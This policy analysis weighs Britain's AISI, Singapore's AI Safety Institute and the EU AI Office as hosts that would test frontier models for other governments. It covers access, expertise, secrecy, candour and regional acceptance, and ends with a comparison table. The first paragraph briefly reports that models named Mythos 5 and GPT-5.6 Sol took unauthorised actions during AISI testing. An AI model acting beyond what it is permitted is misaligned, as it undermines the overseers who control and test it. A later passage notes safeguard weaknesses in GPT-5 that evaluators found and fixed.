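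Another possible explanation is that Anthropic was punishing AISI, which, shortly before the launch, had attributed most of the unauthorised actions in its July testing incident to Mythos 5. But Anthropic also excluded ENISA and every other foreign organisation, which a wish to punish AISI doesn't easily explain. OpenAI still gave AISI early access to its next flagship, even though GPT-5.6 Sol also appeared in AISI's incident report. A third possibility is caution, since Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations after the incidents, but caution would explain a delay in testing better than a rule based on nationality. American influence is the most likely of the three explanations, although nobody has proved it.

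The official who spoke to Politico said the White House made the request so that it could review new models and secure American systems before foreign partners received them. The official said the White House regarded this as its right "because they're American companies", and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. AISI's early access to earlier models does not disprove that, because American agencies may have tested them first.

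The security reason has some merit. A model that finds flaws in widely used software gives whoever holds it a temporary advantage, and a government would want to repair its own systems before others learn of the flaws. But British hospitals and power stations run much of the same software, so delaying AISI's test leaves them exposed for longer. The US government might also be more reluctant to share a model with a host that reported to nine other governments than with one that reported only to its own.

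The claim based on ownership is harder to satisfy. Once American agencies have tested a model and repaired their systems, the security reason for keeping it from allies is much weaker, but the companies will still be American. A government that claims a right to decide on that ground could withhold a model for any reason, including a trade dispute.

Even a limited American right to test models first could leave the host with too little time. If American agencies used the first 20 days of the 30-day preview in the June executive order, AISI could probably finish its automated tests in the remaining 10, but not full red-teaming or uplift studies. Receiving states would get the automated results just before release and the more informative ones only after the model was in use. The two countries' institutes have tested models jointly before, so AISI could in principle use all 30 days if the US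 government let both start together.

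## Britain, Singapore and the European Union as points of contact

In September 2026 no organisation outside the United States had access to Claude Mythos 5.1, so Britain, Singapore and the European Union could not have usefully hosted a point of contact for that model. For most other models, the three differ considerably as hosts. A government choosing between them would want to know whether each can get access to models, test them well, handle secrets and report candidly, and whether neighbouring countries would accept its findings.

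### Britain's test of Claude Mythos Preview

Britain's best argument for serving as a point of contact is its test of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and did not release it to the public, but AISI had access under a voluntary agreement and published its findings six days later. AISI's 2024 plan allowed one to two weeks for automated tests, so it probably had the model before the announcement. AISI reported how well the model could attack weakly defended networks and advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control who can log in and keep comprehensive logs.

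Two days later, the government sent business leaders an open letter about the danger (Farrell, 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*). British companies therefore had official advice eight days after the announcement, as did anyone abroad who read it. Other governments need no agreement with Britain to use a report on AISI's website. A formal arrangement could also cover the period before the announcement, when AISI probably had early results and could have warned its partners privately.

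Farrell attributes the speed partly to how Britain staffs the institute. The institute can offer technical experts double the normal civil service salary because the government counts their pay as research spending, and a streamlined approval process lets it hire them quickly. The experts also work close to senior ministers.

### How other governments responded

Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, told reporters in late April that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister* (2026). AISI was part of her department, so she had reason to promote it, but several agreements did follow.

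Britain signed a pact with Australia on 25 May. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two countries' institutes agreed to share research findings and information about what frontier models can do, and to compare ways of testing them. They may also exchange staff. In October, Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations among the things they will explore. A statement of intent with Norway followed in November. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers AI security, defence and computing power.

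Neither the Australian nor the Canadian announcement commits one country to accept the other's test results. The Canadian text, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, comes closer, because the two governments will work on common standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices. Recognising a partner's practices is a step towards accepting its results. The text also provides for sharing sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A British host could probably send the other four members more detail than it could send anyone else.

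Elsewhere, governments reacted to the model more than to the British test. The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* reported that Singapore's cybersecurity agency urged firms to patch their software and that the European Central Bank tried to find out what the model could mean for banks. It did not link either step to AISI's findings. The European Union wanted access to the model itself. In May, thirty members of the European Parliament asked that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, be enabled to test such systems, according to the Italian site TecnoAndroid's *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA*. The European Commission confirmed ENISA's access to a later version in September, 150 days after AISI's findings on the first version became public.

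This is fairly strong evidence that other governments want to learn how AISI tests models, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a British report instead of testing a model themselves. It was still reasonable for the EU to want its own access, because AISI had tested an earlier version of the model, and on a simulated network that may not resemble European ones.

### The offer to "middle powers"

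Kendall set out a broader plan at RUSI on 28 April for Britain to work with middle powers, which are countries with considerable wealth and influence that are not superpowers. She named France, Germany and Canada among them. Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, argued that Britain would gain leverage by becoming an "indispensable partner" in technology. She proposed that these countries invest together in the parts of the AI industry where they are strong and combine their efforts on resilience, including AI security.

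In her second proposal, Kendall offered to share AISI's research and experience and to help partners build their own capabilities. Partners who accepted would become better at testing models themselves, or at least at judging AISI's reports. She did not offer to test models on their behalf, as a single point of contact would. She also stressed that none of this should weaken Britain's relationship with the United States, on which AISI's access depends.

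Coleman and Lawrence report in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* that, since the speech, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has disbanded Kendall's department, set up an AI taskforce under Lord Vallance and invited the AI minister to attend Cabinet. These changes may well give AI more weight in government, but a receiving state would be relying on an institute whose parent department was disbanded within months of its minister's offer.

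Burnham's aims are more ambitious than Kendall's were. He told the United Nations in September that Britain would lead work on a global agreement and that AI would be the main focus of its G20 presidency, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use the presidency to lead on global safeguards but needs the support of the United States and China. A testing arrangement among middle powers could go ahead without China, though the United States could still prevent it by withholding models.

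Meanwhile, many of the possible receiving states have organised without Britain. In September the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a call for control of frontier models, which more than 20 countries and the EU joined. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that the leaders asked for mandatory testing before release, and for countries in every region to have access to "trusted evaluation", which is close to asking for a host. Australia, Canada and Singapore signed, but Britain did not, as Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) pointed out. Britain could still test models for the signatories, but its absence will not help persuade them that it shares their aims.

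Canada could also rival Britain for the leading role. At a meeting at the British High Commission in Ottawa in June, policy advisers discussed a new middle-power authority over AI companies, perhaps led by Canada and separate from both superpowers. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes an unnamed adviser who doubted that anything would happen if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development. Carney had reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition.

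### The case for London and the objections to it

Granados Hernández's August article for CEPA makes the fullest case for a British evaluator. She argues that governments do not want to depend on the companies' own claims or on classified American assessments, and that London is currently the best place for an independent review. Her evidence includes more than a dozen weaknesses that AISI found in OpenAI's GPT-5, all of which the company fixed before release. She writes that they would have allowed users to develop biological weapons. That is a strong claim, since someone who got past the model's safeguards would still have to make the weapon after getting answers.

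Granados Hernández also points out that the institute hired well-known researchers from Google DeepMind and other developers, which helped the companies to trust it. She adds that Britain belongs to the Five Eyes and has a large AI industry but is outside the EU's AI Act, and that both Washington and Brussels respect the institute. She was a Google Public Policy Fellow when she wrote this. AISI tests Google's models, and Google might well prefer a voluntary tester to a European regulator. This is a reason to discount the claim that staying outside the AI Act counts in Britain's favour, though it does not make her facts wrong.

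Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up AISI, said that its partnership with the US government was "very robust". A few weeks later the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers. The testers regained access after 17 days, Cavanaugh and Camilleri write. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III with bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The partnership was strong enough for lobbying to succeed, but ten governments' warnings should not depend on a minister's lobbying and a royal summit.

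Bradley has every reason to think well of AISI, so his doubt that any single outside evaluator could set global standards deserves more weight than his praise. Other countries may refuse to let London set their standards, so his doubt counts most against that ambition. But even a host that reported only measurements would need experts on every danger it measured, and AISI does not have them for every danger. Bradley could also imagine safety warnings going to China about a catastrophic danger, such as a model that could help to build a biological weapon. A host might similarly send its full findings to a few partners and urgent warnings to almost anyone.

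In Tech Policy Press on 17 November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI has organised itself around early access to models, which it can no longer count on, and that it needs more to offer. They see growing competition from other public bodies and from American non-profits, and they propose directions that do not depend on a developer's goodwill.

AISI could support Britain's private evaluators. Several other national institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests, and it could become the industry's standard tool. AISI could also define what a firm must be able to do before it may evaluate AI for power stations and similar infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service could certify the firms that qualify. Another option is for AISI to research methods that others have neglected, such as ways to verify what a developer is doing,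 or to identify an AI agent and trace its actions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that AISI must not overstretch its technical staff, and that supporting an industry would need a political decision to widen its mandate.

This plan could both hurt and help a receiving state. If AISI shifted staff away from tests before release, it would do less of the work that other governments find hardest to replace. But certified British firms could test released models for a foreign ministry, and wider use of Inspect would make it easier for partners to rerun AISI's tests. The plan's reasoning is also awkward for any host. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want domestic firms to evaluate AI for Britain's critical infrastructure, a service they call "sovereign assurance", and ministers in Canberra or Oslo could use the same argument to insist on their own evaluators.

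### Singapore's strength in languages

Singapore has a clear claim to do multilingual testing better than the others. Its AI Safety Institute, founded in 2024, led the international network's multilingual exercises, and Singapore's neighbours need such tests more than most countries do. Singapore also has language specialists outside the institute. A government research agency has built MERaLiON, a language model that handles Malay, Tamil, Thai, Indonesian and Vietnamese, according to a press release, PR Newswire's *Singapore's MERaLiON, Southeast Asia's empathetic Large Language Model, Breaks New Ground* (2025). Its developers could help check whether an automated judge has misread an answer in Thai.

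Singapore's institute also tests models for data leaks, fraud, cybersecurity threats and harmful content. The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* reported that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, held the institute up as an example in October 2026. He was urging every nation to build at least a minimum of such infrastructure, whether it develops, borrows or buys AI. His praise is therefore a reason for other countries to copy the institute, but weak evidence about whether they should rely on it.

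Singapore has demonstrated much less than Britain in testing models for the most dangerous capabilities. Its best-known tests used open-weight models or, in the trial with a secure enclave, a closed Google model that was already on sale. These tests are good evidence that its evaluators use careful methods, but they do not show how the evaluators would handle an unreleased model that can break into company networks.

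### Singapore's agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic

Two agreements may give Singapore more access. On 12 June 2026 the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government body responsible for digital industry, signed a memorandum with Microsoft. CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* sets out three areas of work:

- The two sides will do research on AI safety, including tests for agents and for models in several languages.
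- They will exchange research findings and advice on good practice.
- Together with Singapore's institute, they will study how governments and operators of infrastructure could get access to frontier models, and expect to publish a white paper.

The third item suggests that Singapore still lacked secure access to models, since a government that had it would have less need of a paper on how to arrange it. Microsoft could not provide that access alone. It has its own language models and sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's through its cloud service, but Singapore's officials accepted that it is not a leading developer in the way those companies are. It presumably could not share another developer's unreleased model without that developer's consent. Microsoft also has similar agreements with the British and American institutes, so the memorandum does not give Singapore a special position.

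Anthropic followed on 14 October, when it opened an office in Singapore and signed a memorandum with the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. The company promised technical exchanges with the government to evaluate its models for safety and security, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*. This agreement is more valuable for a future host, because Anthropic makes some of the models that governments most want to test. But a technical exchange could range from an occasional meeting to early access to a model, and the announcement included no commitment to testing before release.

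Singapore also has a financial interest in the result. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, invested in Anthropic in September 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round the following February. If the institute reported a serious flaw in one of Anthropic's models, the state's investment could lose value. Britain's acceptance of free credits from developers raises a similar concern, but the credits give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers, not a share in their financial success. GIC and the institute are separate bodies, and nothing suggests that the fund has tried to influence a test. As host, Singapore would still have to tell receiving states about the investment, and a second institute should check its findings on Anthropic.

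Singapore's dealings with other large companies count in its favour, because they show a government that is not afraid of offending business. In *Assurance as Infrastructure*, Lim, who teaches law and computer science at Singapore Management University, notes that the country's financial regulator penalised nine institutions a total of S$27.45 million in July 2025, and that the authorities ordered Meta to act against impersonation scams two months later. Lim explains that Singapore has no general AI law because a small, open economy cannot change how companies abroad build their models by passing a statute, and because predictable rules attract firms. Instead, it relies on existing law, narrow new laws against particular harms, and evidence from tests.

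This approach mostly covers AI systems after a bank or clinic in Singapore has started to use them. Lim acknowledges that it has trouble with dangers that arise in the model itself, or with cyber-attacks launched from abroad using a model. Neighbouring governments would most need a host for those dangers.

Singapore is outside the Five Eyes, so it probably receives less American threat intelligence about AI than Britain does, but can report its findings more freely. For tests in Southeast Asian languages, that freedom matters more than the missing intelligence, because the expertise is local and mostly not secret.

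### Would Southeast Asia accept Singapore's results?

None of Singapore's neighbours appears to have publicly agreed to rely on its evaluations. Governments may have made private arrangements, but a host needs a commitment visible to officials, developers and the public.

In early 2025 Malaysia, not Singapore, announced that it would lead the most obvious regional framework, an AI safety network for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to promote research, responsible use and common standards. *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states’ ability to mitigate risks*, from the think tank ISIS Malaysia, argued that a shared network would be more practical than separate institutes because many member states lack the expertise. It proposed that the network first agree on definitions and guidelines, then build skills and run pilot projects, and finally bring in companies and civil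 society for the long term.

Those are good reasons for a regional host, and Singapore would be the natural choice on technical grounds. But ISIS Malaysia also wrote that Malaysia's own AI office had to build expertise at home before it could lead the region credibly. If Malaysia leads the network and Singapore does most of the testing, the two governments will have to agree on who decides what to test and who reports the results. Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam may also want a say.

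A trade agreement may come to matter more than the safety network. ASEAN planned to sign its Digital Economy Framework Agreement in late 2026. Lim describes its provisions on AI cooperation as non-binding but thinks its rules on common standards could help member states accept one another's evaluations, if the final text extends to AI testing. He calls regional recognition an open question, and it matters to him because an evaluation in Singapore is of little use if nobody abroad accepts it.

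Singapore has made more progress with distant partners. Its institute signed a joint statement on cooperation with France's in May 2025. Singapore and NIST, the American standards agency, have also mapped Singapore's testing framework for AI applications to the American framework for managing AI risks. Lim says that work to align the two countries' standards for mutual recognition is well under way. So far, this work mainly shows companies which requirements in the two frameworks correspond. This could make a Singaporean report easier for an American agency to read, but it does not commit the agency to acting on the report.

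Singapore's diplomacy may make it a good host for a point of contact. The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026) reported that Tan Kiat How, a minister in Singapore's digital ministry, told a forum on business with China in September that countries need common ground on evaluation but need not regulate AI in the same way. A government that works with both China and the United States is easier for a divided region to accept. But working with both could also make American officials slower to approve Singapore's access to a model, particularly one that is very good at hacking.

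### The European Union's legal powers

Of the three, only the EU can order a developer to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier* (2026) sets out these powers.

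Under the AI Act, the Office may evaluate a model if the provider's documents do not show whether it has complied, or if it wants to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a danger from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. The Act lists the ability to find and exploit software flaws among the capabilities that can create such a risk, as Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* explains. The Commission has several powers that AISI lacks. For an evaluation, it can ask for access through the ordinary interface or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

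The Act applies to models that providers place on the EU market, so it is doubtful whether the Office could demand access to a model that is still unreleased or that only American organisations may use. ENISA did not get access to Mythos 5.1 through the Act.

The EU's powers also seem to have played little part in its recent successes. ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after launch, TecnoAndroid reports, and Mythos 5 in September. Anthropic had offered access in May, before the powers took effect, and Bloomberg reports that the Commission credited "constructive engagement", although TecnoAndroid presents the Mythos 5 case as one of the first uses of the new law. The law may have encouraged Anthropic to finish the negotiations, but that is hard to show from the outside. ENISA got both models after launch. Kendall said in April that the capabilities of AI models were doubling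 every four months. If so, they more than doubled in the 156 days between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the confirmation of ENISA's access.

### What the EU can test itself

The EU had to decide which of its own institutions would test models before it could serve as a point of contact for others. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that when OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model in May, a spokesman named ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's digital department as possible recipients. He gave no details of how they would keep the model secure. The EU now tests cyber capabilities at ENISA, and the Commission has the power to act on the results.

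Staffing is another weakness of the AI Office. Farrell, writing in April, credited the Office with real expertise on frontier models, but its technology specialists had contracts that the Commission renewed every year for at most six years. Experts with other offers will hesitate to accept such terms, and testing frontier models depends on people who have seen several generations of them. The Office had advertised for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024 and still had none in April. It ran models in only one of the network's three joint exercises.

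Martino Lena adds that access alone will not give the Office a full picture. A developer has to decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. These choices shape the result, but providers do not have to disclose them as choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without requiring providers to make particular ones. It would also help a host, because AISI's readers need to know why it stopped after ten attempts at a simulated attack instead of a hundred. Hungary has suggested going further and placing EU safety teams inside the developers' laboratories, which would need the companies' cooperation or a new law.

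The EU can probably get access to a reluctant developer's model more reliably than Britain can, but it may learn less from each test because developers are wary of regulators.

### Secrets, France and the member states

The EU's rules for classified information set four levels of secrecy, require clearance from a member state's security authority and follow the same principle of originator control as the British and American rules. The EU and the United States have also had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2007. An American agency could therefore send a secret finding to a cleared official in Brussels. It might choose not to, because the official may want to tell 27 governments with very different security services and relations with Washington.

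The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act does not cover it. National governments hold the intelligence about foreign hackers and the knowledge of nuclear weapons. France, the EU's only nuclear power, is the clearest case. Its institute, INESIA, brings together existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat helps steer it. France could use that secretariat to receive material that the AI Office could not, and could use the material to write tests. But it would have no duty to share the results with Germany or the Commission.

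The most workable arrangement would probably be for the AI Office to negotiate with developers and run the tests that need no state secrets, and to leave the rest to a few national institutes. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to run evaluations on its behalf, and a national institute could take that role if it met the Act's conditions on independence. But the Commission would then have to base a public decision on evidence that it could not fully show to the company or to a court, a problem AISI avoids because it makes no decisions.

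The EU is furthest ahead on acceptance. The AI Act is already law in all 27 member states, so if the Commission restricts a dangerous model, the restriction applies throughout the EU without a vote in each country. This goes well beyond the shared data that Britain or Singapore might hope to offer. The restriction does not cover every use, because a member state's army or intelligence service can judge a model for itself. It also does not bind governments outside the EU, although they could follow it.

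The EU is less certain to report bad news about an important model. TecnoAndroid notes that the Commission has agreed to soften parts of the Act to improve competitiveness, and that the United States now treats European technology rules as a subject for trade negotiations. If the Commission wants lower tariffs, it has a reason to delay a harsh decision about an American model. Member states might resist such a delay, but they also have exports to protect.

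Farrell wants Britain and the EU to work together, with British experts finding the dangers and the EU using its law to enforce a response. The AI Office is free to open an investigation based on what AISI publishes. A closer arrangement would be harder, because some developers might stop giving AISI access to their models if they expected anything it found to reach a regulator in Brussels.

### The three candidates compared

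The ratings in this table are the author's own judgements of how suitable each candidate is as a host for other governments, which is a stricter test than whether it serves its own public well.

| Question | Britain | Singapore | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it get access? | Good, but revocable: several models before release, none by right | Limited: recent agreements promise cooperation, with no public promise of early access | Fair: legal powers for models on its market, but its best-known tests came after launch |
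| Can it test well? | Strong, with the fullest public record on dangerous capabilities | Strong on languages, unproven on the most dangerous capabilities | Fair: some expertise, insecure contracts and duties split between bodies |
| Can it handle secrets? | Strong at receiving them, weak at passing them on outside the Five Eyes | Fair: probably receives fewer, but controls more of what it finds | Fair: common rules exist, but the most sensitive knowledge stays with national governments |
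| Would it report candidly? | Good: publishes unwelcome findings and its own mistakes | Uncertain: a willing enforcer whose state fund has invested in Anthropic | Uncertain: independent of developers' favour, but exposed to pressure over trade |
| Would its region accept the findings? | Uncertain: many interested partners, no known commitment | Uncertain: no neighbour known to have agreed | Strong for decisions under the AI Act, weak on national security |
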